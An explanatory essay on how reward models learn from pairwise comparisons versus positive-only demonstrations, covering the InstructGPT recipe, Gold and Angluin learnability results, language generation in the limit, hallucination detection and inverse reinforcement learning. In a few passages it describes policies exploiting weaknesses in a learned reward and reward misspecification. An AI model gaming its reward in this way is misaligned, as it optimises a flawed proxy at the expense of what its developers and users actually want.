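# Pairwise Preferences and Positive-Only Demonstrations in Reward Modelling

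## What a reward model learns from comparisons and from demonstrations

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train AI systems, especially language models. A system in training produces far more responses than people can grade, so developers collect human judgements on a small share of them, fit a function to those judgements, and use the function to score the rest. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way, with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the programs did.

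People usually want a reward model's score to track a concept, such as helpfulness or safety, that nobody has a formula for. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. For example, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, and a harmless one politely refuses to help build a bomb. The paper acknowledges that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective. So people give examples instead, either by writing a good response (a demonstration) or by judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better (a pairwise comparison). Models fitted to these two kinds of evidence can learn quite different standards for a good response, even when the people who supplied the evidence wanted the same thing.

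### Where the reward model sits in training

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. With help from about 40 contractors, they turned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, into InstructGPT, an assistant that follows instructions.

The contractors first wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to give those answers high probability. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. It produces a policy, which is the usual term for the system being trained when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

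The team built the reward model next. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from the team's own models. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so this method produces many comparisons with little effort. The team then removed the last layer of the SFT model and trained the rest to output one number instead of a next word, with the preferred response in each pair getting the higher number.

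In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The prompts for this stage, some 31,000 of them, carried no human labels at all. If the reward model has the wrong idea of a good answer, no person stands between that mistake and the policy. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the policy they had started with. For each response the quantity to maximise is

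r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the SFT policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the new policy produces much more often than the old one did has to earn its place with a higher score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and so most people call this the KL penalty. Developers can also go round the loop again: gather new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, refit the reward model, and train further.

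The recipe is now one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which uses reward models) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no reward model is necessary. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, also notes that the developers of GLM-5 and of the Kimi models have dropped the penalty from their 2026 recipes, and argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. But verifiable rewards only work for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code with tests. Developers still need some learned stand-in for human judgement to assess whether an explanation was clear or a refusal warranted.

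### One record of each kind

A demonstration record consists of a prompt and an answer that somebody wrote for it. In the InstructGPT data, the prompt might ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and the answer would be a contractor's five ideas. The record contains no bad answer, so a dataset made entirely of such records is positive-only, meaning that every labelled example belongs to the concept being learned.

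A comparison record consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives an example with two answers about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris." The other adds that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the annotator prefers it. Both answers name the right city, and the record shows that the longer one won but not why, so a model fitted to it could learn to reward the extra facts or the extra words.

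People can compare things other than text. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game. People could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the team discarded the pair. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, as Anthropic did with an eight-point scale in its early Claude work. According to Lambert, though, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

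These records are also noisy. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so a different contractor would have swapped the labels on roughly one pair in four.

A demonstration shows an answer that its writer considers good, with no worse answer for contrast. A comparison provides that contrast, but the preferred answer may only be the better of two terrible ones. The training objective doesn't fix an absolute level of quality either, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores (under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer is a logistic function of that difference). Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, so they shifted the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged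 0.

### Where the two approaches came from

Learning from demonstrations is the older of the two approaches, and it developed around robots and driving. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals by watching it act. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, according to the entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for solving it and found that a large set of different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty they called degeneracy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to teaching by example. Driving is easier to demonstrate than to specify with a reward function. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well",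 with its trade-offs between speed, following distance and choice of lane.

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that people cannot easily demonstrate, such as moving a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human one, but where they can often recognise good movement. Building on earlier, smaller-scale work with preferences, they trained simulated robots to perform novel behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human feedback. Other researchers applied the method to language models, first for continuing text in a given style and for summaries, and InstructGPT extended it to instructions of all kinds. By then the procedure was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, addresses nearly the same question as learning a reward from comparisons, yet Lambert finds it "oddly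 absent" from RLHF practice. InstructGPT uses demonstrations to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model.

### Producing a good answer and judging any answer

That division of labour makes sense because a policy only has to produce one good answer to each prompt, while a reward model has to score any answer, including those no competent person would write, since a half-trained policy will produce them.

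Success at producing good behaviour does not carry over to judging it, as Abbeel and Ng's driving work shows. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features of the drive, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose running totals for those features are close to the expert's. Any weighted sum of nearly equal totals is nearly equal, so the learner does about as well as the expert under the true reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm can therefore produce good driving without recovering the expert's reward function, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that it may never recover it.

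Suppose the model has to rank two bad drives, one in which the car tailgates and one in which it scrapes along the kerb. The ranking depends entirely on the weights, and matching the expert did not determine them. A reward model has to rank bad behaviour like this throughout reinforcement learning, while the policy moves towards whatever the model overrates. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons on new behaviour during training, partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

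People, by contrast, find it "far easier to judge than to generate", as Lambert writes, and can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is a good practical reason to collect comparisons, but it does not show that a small number of easy human judgments is enough to learn a function that judges every other case correctly.

### Four answers and five rules

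We can use a small example to count what each kind of record rules out. Suppose someone asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, and only four answers are possible. Answer A gives only the right year, B gives the right year in a long paragraph, C gives the wrong year in a long paragraph, and D gives only the wrong year. Suppose also that there are only five candidate rules for what makes an answer good. Each rule accepts some answers and rejects the others, so we can turn it into a reward model by scoring accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0.

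| Rule | A: accurate, short | B: accurate, long | C: inaccurate, long | D: inaccurate, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate and long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate or long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose people actually want accurate answers. A learned concept is over-general if it accepts answers it should reject. "Accurate or long" is over-general because it accepts C, the long wrong answer, and "anything" also accepts D, the short wrong answer. A learned concept is over-specific if it rejects answers it should accept. "Accurate and long" is over-specific because it rejects A, the short right answer. "Long" is both over-general and over-specific because it accepts C and rejects A.

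Suppose the only evidence is a single demonstration, B. The column for B contains only 1s, so all five rules fit the data equally well and the concept is underdetermined. More copies of B would not change the table. A learner might still favour one of the rules, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model surely does, since it is unlikely to give much weight to "anything" as a theory of good answers. But that preference comes from the learner and its earlier training, not from the demonstration.

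If we replace the demonstration with one comparison, in which B is better than C, we can require a rule to score B strictly higher than C. This eliminates "long", "accurate or long" and "anything", which each give both answers a 1. Only "accurate" and "accurate and long" remain.

If B only had to score at least as high as C, rather than strictly higher, all five rules would survive, because none of them scores C above B. The strict requirement better reflects real training, where a tie means predicting a coin toss between the two answers, and the model can fit the record better by pulling the scores apart. The choice of pair also matters. If the labeller had compared B with D, the short wrong answer, four of the five rules would have survived, because B is both more accurate and longer than D. C is a more useful comparison because it matches B in length but differs in accuracy.

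Training with the wrong rule results in reward misspecification, a difference between the reward that training optimises and what people want. The harm depends on the rule and what it is used for. If the reward is "long", the long wrong answer scores as high as the long right one, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to get the year right. If the reward is "accurate and long", the policy learns to give B every time. B is a perfectly good answer, so somebody who looked only at the policy's output might never notice a problem. But a judge using the same rule would mark down every short correct answer. Comparing B with C cannot reveal this fault, because the two surviving rules disagree only about A, which the labeller never saw.

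## What positive examples alone can establish

One good answer about the Berlin Wall eliminated none of the five candidate rules. Adding A, the short right answer, would eliminate "long" and "accurate and long", because both reject it. But "accurate or long" and "anything" accept every right answer, so no number of right answers could eliminate either of them.

Learning theorists have studied this problem since 1967, when E. Mark Gold analysed what a learner can work out about a language from correct sentences alone. Gold defined a language as a set of strings, so his results hold for any concept that divides responses into members and non-members.

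### Gold's guessing game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) presents Gold's setting as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate concepts L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. The adversary secretly picks one, K, and shows its members one at a time. It can show them in any order and repeat them, but every member must eventually appear. After each example, the learner guesses which concept on the list is K. It never sees a non-member, can't ask whether a particular string belongs to K, and gets no feedback on its guesses. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct after some point, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

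Demonstrations fit this setting fairly well. K is the set of good responses to some prompt, each example is a demonstration, and the list contains every rule that the reward model could represent. (Developers sometimes add a pile of unlabelled responses, an approach known as positive-unlabelled learning, but Gold's learner gets nothing of the kind.)

If the learner's current guess leaves out some member of K, that member will eventually appear and refute it. But if the guess contains all of K and more, no example will ever contradict it, because every example the adversary can show is in K and so also in the guess. A learner that changes its guess only when an example contradicts it will therefore never abandon an over-general guess.

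A sensible learner guesses the narrowest concept that fits the examples and widens it when a new example falls outside it. This sometimes works, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's list of two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner guesses "even length" until it sees a string of odd length, and then switches. It ends up right in both cases, but no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure, because K could still be either set after a million even-length strings. The strategy can fail on longer lists, which may have no narrowest concept to start from.

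### Tell-tale sets

In a very simple case, a learner that sees only safe responses can still eventually settle on which response is dangerous. A prompt has infinitely many possible responses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and exactly one is dangerous. The candidate safety concepts are "everything except response 1", "everything except response 2", and so on. The learner always guesses that the dangerous response is the lowest-numbered one it hasn't seen. If the dangerous response is number 40, responses 1 to 39 will all eventually appear, and from then on the guess stays at 40.

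Suppose we add one more candidate, "everything", for the case in which no response is dangerous. No learner can handle this longer list. The adversary can hold back response 1 and show the others in order. Eventually the learner has to guess "everything except response 1", because that would be the truth if the adversary continued this way forever. As soon as it does, the adversary shows response 1 and starts holding back the lowest-numbered response it hasn't shown yet, say 58. When the learner eventually guesses "everything except response 58", as it must, the adversary shows 58, and so on. The adversary ends up showing every response, so K is "everything", and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times. A learner that kept guessing "everything" would avoid this, but it would fail whenever there really was a dangerous response.

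Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same kind of argument with arithmetic progressions. The adversary repeatedly leads the learner to guess that the sequence has a lowest member, then shows it a lower one.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition that separates lists like these. A learner can identify every concept on a list from positive examples if and only if each concept L has a tell-tale, meaning a finite set T of members of L such that

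no concept on the list contains all of T and lies strictly inside L.

Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L and rule out any narrower candidate. In the Berlin Wall table, the tell-tale for "accurate" is the single answer A, because the only narrower candidate, "accurate and long", doesn't contain A. For "accurate or long" the tell-tale is A and C together, and for "anything" it is D.

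Tell-tales are enough because the learner can always guess the first concept on the list that fits all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. The tell-tale of the true concept K will appear eventually, so K will qualify. Any earlier concept that leaves out part of K will eventually be refuted by an example. The remaining earlier concepts are strictly broader than K, and they never qualify. If the whole tell-tale of such a concept appeared, K would contain that tell-tale while lying strictly inside the concept, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids.

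If exactly one response is always dangerous, no candidate concept lies inside another, so each trivially has a tell-tale. But if "everything" is added as a candidate, it has no tell-tale. Any finite set of responses misses some response s, so "everything except s" contains the whole set and lies strictly inside "everything".

An infinite list with plenty of nesting can still pass. Let the candidates be the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since any other candidate that contains 6 also contains all of its multiples. A learner can simply guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. (A 2025 paper on detecting hallucinations offers this class as an example of one that nobody can identify. That looks like a slip, and the paper's theorems don't rely on it.)

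Most reasonably rich lists of candidate rules fail the condition. Gold had already shown that learners cannot identify the regular languages from positive examples alone, though these are among the simplest families studied in computer science. A large neural network can presumably represent a very permissive rule and also thousands of versions of it that each exclude a few cases, so the failing example above is not unusual.

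### Producing new good answers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game and changed what the learner has to do. Instead of naming K, it must produce a string that belongs to K and that the adversary hasn't shown yet. They call this generation in the limit, and the learner succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on. It still gets no feedback and sees no negative examples. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite concepts, including all the lists on which identification is impossible. (The concepts have to be infinite, or the learner would run out of new strings.)

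*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the algorithm compactly. After n examples, it arranges candidates that fit the examples into a chain in which each is a subset of the one before. It then takes the last candidate in the chain that is also among the first n on the original list, and outputs a new string from it. After enough examples, K is permanently in the chain. Every later candidate in the chain is a subset of K, so the output is valid whether it comes from K or from one of those subsets.

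When the list has at most one dangerous response, the learner can use a much simpler method. It skips the lowest-numbered response that hasn't appeared yet and gives the next one. If response 40 is dangerous, the learner always skips it once 1 to 39 have appeared. If nothing is dangerous, skipping does no harm. The learner eventually avoids any dangerous response for good, without finding out whether there is one.

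Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their algorithm may lose variety in avoiding errors, drawing on thinner and thinner parts of K. They left open whether a learner could do better. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked for a model whose possible outputs eventually cover all the unseen members of K and nothing else. They showed that for a large class of language models, including those that predict one token at a time, this is impossible from positive examples alone on most lists. With negative examples as well, it becomes possible on every countable list. Avoiding errors alone is easier, since a model can do it by always outputting the same valid sentence.

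A policy that loses some variety, like the one that gives B every time, can often still perform well. This helps explain how supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations can produce a decent assistant even though the demonstrations don't determine what counts as a good answer.

### Detecting bad answers

A judge cannot play safe in the same way, because somebody else chooses what it judges. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies the consequences. It treats each candidate concept as a possible world, made up of the statements true in it, and adds a language model whose possible outputs form a set G. The detector sees true statements one at a time, as in Gold's game. At each step it can also check finitely many statements against the candidates and against G. It has to decide whether G contains anything false,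 and it succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on.

A detector can provably succeed on exactly those lists that a learner can identify. One half of the proof is unsurprising. If a learner can identify K, the detector takes the learner's current guess, checks a growing number of statements, and raises an alarm if it finds one that is in G but outside the guess.

The other half of the argument builds an identifier from a working detector. Positive examples eliminate every candidate that leaves out part of K. The remaining candidates are K and those that are too broad, which Gold's learner could not tell apart. The identifier therefore runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as the output set of a language model. A candidate that is too broad contains something false, so the detector will eventually flag it. The identifier guesses the first candidate that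 fits the examples and has not been flagged. A detector would therefore supply the information that positive examples lack, but on most lists it has no way to get that information.

Karbasi and colleagues then gave the detector labelled negatives. The adversary now has to go through all possible statements, true and false, and label each one correctly. With this data, detection is possible on every countable list. The detector only has to check whether any statement labelled false is in G, because any falsehood in G will eventually appear with its label.

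This second result is limited in practice because the detector succeeds by waiting for the adversary to label the offending statement, and no real labeller will get through all possible responses. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negatives a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Much presumably depends on which negatives people choose, especially whether they include near misses, which differ from a good response in only one important respect. The paper also calls negative feedback "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but this is true only for lists that fail Angluin's condition.

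A reward model also has to evaluate responses, but it scores them one at a time rather than as a whole set. A rule that accepts a response only if it has already appeared as a demonstration will eventually be right about any given response, because every good response eventually appears and no bad one does. But at any given moment the rule rejects nearly all good responses, so it is useless for scoring new ones. A useful reward model has to be right about responses that have not been demonstrated. If from some point on it were right about all responses at once, comparing its outputs with the candidates would identify K. So on a list that fails Angluin's condition, no amount of positive data can guarantee such a reward model.

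### What the idealised setting leaves out

Positive examples may still be useful for training judges, because Gold's setting is extreme in several ways.

Removing the adversary doesn't help much, even though it looks like the most unrealistic part, since contractors who write demonstrations are not trying to trick anyone. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the examples are random draws from some unknown distribution that gives every member of K a positive probability, and still get their impossibility result. Karbasi and colleagues say their result also carries over to random examples.

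The requirement of perfect accuracy matters more. On the list with at most one dangerous response, a learner that always guesses "everything" is wrong about at most one response, so it is highly accurate by any ordinary measure. That error matters only if the policy produces the dangerous response during reinforcement learning, since training cannot reinforce a response that never comes up. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a more forgiving task, in which the detector only has to flag when the share of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

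The setting also assumes that every response is either in the concept or outside it, that all examples are correct, and that there are no prompts. It puts no limit on computing power or the number of examples. Most of these simplifications make the learner's job easier, so the impossibility results still hold without them. But a developer with 13,000 demonstrations can conclude very little from a guarantee of success "in the limit".

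Finally, Gold's learner has no basis for favouring one surviving candidate over another, whereas a reward model built on a pretrained language model does. Even without expectations from pretraining, a learner can infer something from the absence of certain examples.

### Evidence from missing examples

If the rule for the Berlin Wall question were really "anything", it would be odd for six good answers in a row to be accurate. A learner can treat this as evidence, provided it assumes that somebody drew the examples from the concept. Suppose each example is an independent draw, with every answer that the rule accepts equally likely. A rule that accepts two answers then gives each example a probability of 1/2, and a rule that accepts four gives it only 1/4. By Bayes' rule, after n examples,

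P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × (1 / number of answers the rule accepts)ⁿ

as long as the rule accepts every example, and zero otherwise. Psychologists who build Bayesian models of generalisation call this the size principle. Among the rules that fit, the smaller ones gain on the larger ones with every new example.

The table gives the results for the five rules, starting with a probability of 20% for each.

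| Rule | Answers accepted | After one A and one B | After six examples, both A and B among them | After six Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 59% | 91% | 1.5% |
| Long | 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Accurate and long | 1 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Accurate or long | 3 | 26% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Anything | 4 | 15% | 1% | under 0.1% |

When the examples include both kinds of right answer, the learner does well. It never rules out "accurate or long" or "anything", but after six examples it assigns them a combined probability of only 9%. The probability that C, the long wrong answer, is acceptable therefore falls from 41% after two examples to 9% after six, which is much of the reduction a negative example would produce.

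After six copies of B, however, the learner assigns 97% probability to "accurate and long", which is over-specific. A and C each get a probability of about 1.7%, so a reward model built on these probabilities would score the short right answer exactly as low as the long wrong one. Yet the contractors may have written six long answers because they like writing long answers, or because somebody told them to be thorough. The learner has treated a habit of the writers as a requirement of the concept, and more examples from the same writers would only strengthen this error.

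The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about sampling. Suppose instead that somebody picked A and B for reasons unrelated to their quality, and a labeller then confirmed that both are good. Each of the three rules that accept both answers gives those labels probability one, so the rules stay at a third each, no matter how many such examples follow. Real demonstrations fall somewhere between these cases, because people write them to be good but don't draw them evenly from everything that would count as good. An even draw is impossible when a concept has infinitely many members, so the learner would need to know what distribution the writers follow, which Kalavasis and colleagues leave unknown.

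People seem to be somewhat sensitive to how examples were chosen. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the concept than when he left this open or ruled it out, but they did not follow it consistently.

Supervised fine-tuning has something like the size principle built in. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability assigned to C and D is unavailable for the answers in the training data, and a policy fitted to six Bs will put nearly all its probability on B. A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so if it is trained only to score the demonstrations highly, a function that gives every possible response a high score fits perfectly. To learn anything from positive examples, a reward model needs something else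 in its training that pushes scores down.

### Pairs that differ

A pairwise comparison puts a second response next to the good one. It can be seen as a positive example and a negative example in one record, and it helps to consider the two separately.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied undirected pairs. Their learner sees two responses and knows that exactly one belongs to the concept, but not which one. Every member of K must appear in some pair. People collect data like this when individual labels are sensitive or expensive. In the Berlin Wall example, an undirected pair of B and C eliminates the same three rules as the comparison "B is better than C". But it would not eliminate a sixth rule, "inaccurate", which also separates B from C but accepts C instead of B.

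Li and colleagues proved that, when all the data are correct, undirected pairs are strictly weaker than positive examples, setting aside concepts that accept everything or nothing. A learner can identify from positive examples any list of concepts that it can identify from undirected pairs, but some very easy lists can be identified only from positive examples. Suppose the good answers are either all the English ones or all the French ones. A learner can tell which from a single positive example, but not from any number of undirected pairs that each contain one English and one French answer.

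A single error in the data can prevent the learner from identifying the dangerous response from positive examples alone. In the earlier list, where exactly one response is dangerous, an adversary allowed one false example among the positives can show every response in order, and any of them could be the false one. With pairs, every correct pair contains the dangerous response, so the learner can look for the response missing from the fewest pairs. In a worked example by Li and colleagues, response 3 is dangerous and one of the six pairs is corrupt. Response 3 is missing from one pair, and every other response is missing from at least four. The method works for any finite number of corrupt pairs, and the learner doesn't need to know the number.

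However, for every known number of corrupted observations from one upwards, a learner can identify some lists from positives but not from pairs. In an example with one error, all the candidates share an infinite set of good responses, each also accepts two special responses of its own, and all reject some further response. With at most one false positive in the stream, both special responses can appear only for the right candidate. But an adversary with pairs can pair the shared responses with the response that all candidates reject, and one candidate's special responses with another's, and every such pair is correct for both candidates. Neither kind of data is therefore stronger than the other when the number of errors is known. Pairs do well on the dangerous-response list because each correct pair contains a non-member, while a correct positive example does not.

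As Li and colleagues note, the preference "x is better than y" shows which item is better, which their pairs do not. But it doesn't show that one is good and the other bad, which is what made their pairs useful. Both may be good, as with Lambert's two correct answers about the capital of France, or both may be terrible.

Reading a comparison as a pair of labels can therefore eliminate the correct rule. Suppose a person wants accurate answers above all but likes some detail, and so prefers B to A. If we label B as in the concept and A as out, we eliminate "accurate", the rule this person actually holds, and keep "long" and "accurate and long". Suppose the same person prefers C to D because a long wrong answer at least has some useful history in it. Read as labels, this comparison leaves "long" and "accurate or long". The only rule that fits both comparisons is "long", which accepts C, a wrong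 answer, and rejects A, a right one.

The theorem about labelled negatives supports RLHF less directly than Karbasi and colleagues suggest. They present it as an explanation of why human feedback has proved so useful, but their detector receives statements that somebody has marked as false, whereas a comparison in RLHF shows only that one answer was preferred to another.

A reward model can score answers without turning comparisons into labels. It could score B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, which agrees with both of this person's preferences and keeps the right answers above the wrong ones. Swapping the scores of A and C would fit the preferences equally well, unless somebody compares those two. Even a complete ranking doesn't show which answers are acceptable, because a person who would accept only B and a person who would accept all four could rank them in the same order.

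## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

A person who writes a demonstration presumably chose it because it seemed better than the alternatives. Gold's learner doesn't use this fact and treats the demonstration only as a member of a set. Inverse reinforcement learning does use it, by making an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses and then looking for a reward that would explain the choices. How much it can infer depends heavily on that assumption.

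### A demonstrator who is always right

Suppose a contractor always picks an answer with the highest possible reward, and always answers the Berlin Wall question with B, which gives the right year in a long paragraph. Any reward that scores B at least as high as A, C and D explains this choice. One such reward is zero for every answer, which makes them all tie for best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

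An optimal demonstrator shows only some of the best answers. They have no need to show all of them, so we can't tell whether an answer they left out is just as good as one they showed. We also can't tell which of two omitted answers is better.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward. But if scores have to lie between 0 and 1, it gives B a 1 and the other three answers a 0, which is the over-specific rule "accurate and long". The method can also fail when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues note that there may then be no reward that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

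The ambiguity is harmless as long as the policy can keep giving B. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli consider what happens when the environment changes or somebody adds a constraint, because rewards that explain the same behaviour may then lead to different policies. Suppose a user wants an answer of at most ten words, which leaves only A and D. A reward for accuracy scores A higher because D has the wrong year, but a reward that gives 1 to B and 0 to everything else scores A and D equally.

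### A demonstrator who sometimes slips

Ziebart and colleagues assume that people usually choose well but not always, and that the worse an option is, the less often they choose it. For answers to a prompt, the assumption is

P(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how careless the demonstrator is. When β is close to 0 they almost always give the best answer, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. (Ziebart and colleagues' own formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

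Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log P(y | x) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. So if we know β and how often the demonstrator would give each answer, we know the reward up to one constant per prompt. This is much more than we could learn from an optimal demonstrator. It also rules out the zero reward, under which the contractor would answer at random.

If we don't know β, we can't determine the reward's scale either. Rewards of 5, 1 and 0 with β = 1 lead to the same choices as rewards of 10, 2 and 0 with β = 2. Because of the constant for each prompt, we also can't tell whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another, though this doesn't matter for a policy that answers one prompt at a time.

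Inferring a reward is harder when the demonstrator takes a series of actions, because they might choose an action for its own sake or only for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out which rewards produce a given policy in this setting, assuming the same kind of partly random choice. They showed that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees the demonstrator act in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on future rewards. For language models, researchers often avoid the problem by treating a whole response as a single action.

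A drawback of this assumption is that it equates popularity with quality. If contractors write "The Wall fell in 1989" ten times as often as "1989 was the year the Wall fell", the first sentence gets a reward 2.3β higher, although nobody thinks it is a better answer.

We also have to decide what counts as one choice. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them start along the same road. A driver who chooses between whole routes takes each a third of the time. A driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. If we saw this second split, we would conclude that drivers like all three routes equally if we assumed they choose at each junction, but that they prefer the separate one if we assumed they choose between whole routes. The same problem arises with text, since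 a writer might plan a whole answer or make it up word by word.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 quantities, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and fitted a weight to each. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These results are decent evidence that the model predicts taxi drivers' routes, but much weaker evidence that it found the right reward, because the test contains hardly any information about routes that no sensible driver would take.

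### A choice from every possible answer

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same formula to many kinds of human feedback by changing the set of options. A person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible answer, while a person making a pairwise comparison chooses from two, which reduces the formula to the Bradley–Terry model.

Seen this way, a demonstration is a judgement that one answer beats a vast number of others. This gives a reward model the downward push that it lacks when it simply learns to score demonstrations highly. To fit the formula, training raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers the scores of the other answers that the current model expects. (Methods that train a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's own outputs rely on a similar contrast.)

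However, most of the evidence concerns the best answers. Suppose three possible answers have rewards of 5, 1 and 0. The table shows how often a demonstrator would give each.

| Reward | Always optimal | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |

With β = 1, a set of a hundred demonstrations will contain two or three bad answers on average, and about one set in twelve will contain none. This gives us very little evidence about which of the two bad answers is worse. If we ask the same person to compare those two directly, they will choose the better one 73% of the time.

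A demonstration that shows one of the two bad answers shows the better one 73% of the time, so it is exactly as informative as one comparison for ranking them. But only about one demonstration in 41 shows either bad answer, so we would need around 4,100 demonstrations to rank the two as reliably as 100 comparisons would. This number grows very quickly as the best answer improves, because the bad answers then appear in fewer demonstrations.

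A more careless demonstrator can provide more evidence about how bad answers compare with each other. With β = 2, bad answers appear in 18% of demonstrations, although each one is weaker evidence because the demonstrator chooses between bad answers more randomly. A perfect demonstrator never gives a bad answer, so its demonstrations provide no such evidence.

In practice, we can't estimate P(y | x) by counting how often contractors give each answer, because almost no long answer appears twice. We would have to estimate it with a model, for example one trained by supervised fine-tuning, and compute the reward from the model's log-probabilities. The model fits the demonstrations almost equally well whether it gives a terrible answer a probability of one in a million or one in a billion, but the inferred reward changes by 6.9β. With β = 1, that is more than the gap between the best and worst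 answers in the table. So the reward is least reliable for bad answers, which a half-trained policy is likely to produce.

The person may also not have considered all the options. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model as if drivers chose from a smaller class of reasonably good routes, mainly to save computing time. This is probably also closer to how drivers think. But because terrible routes are left out, the fit doesn't count a driver's failure to take one as evidence against it.

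### Inferring what is forbidden

A presumed negative is an answer that a demonstrator could have given but didn't. The learner treats it as bad even though nobody has judged it. Presumed negatives are the main source of evidence in constraint inference.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) assumes that we already know the ordinary reward, such as getting somewhere quickly, and infers what the demonstrator must not do. If the demonstrator keeps taking a slow route past an obvious shortcut, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

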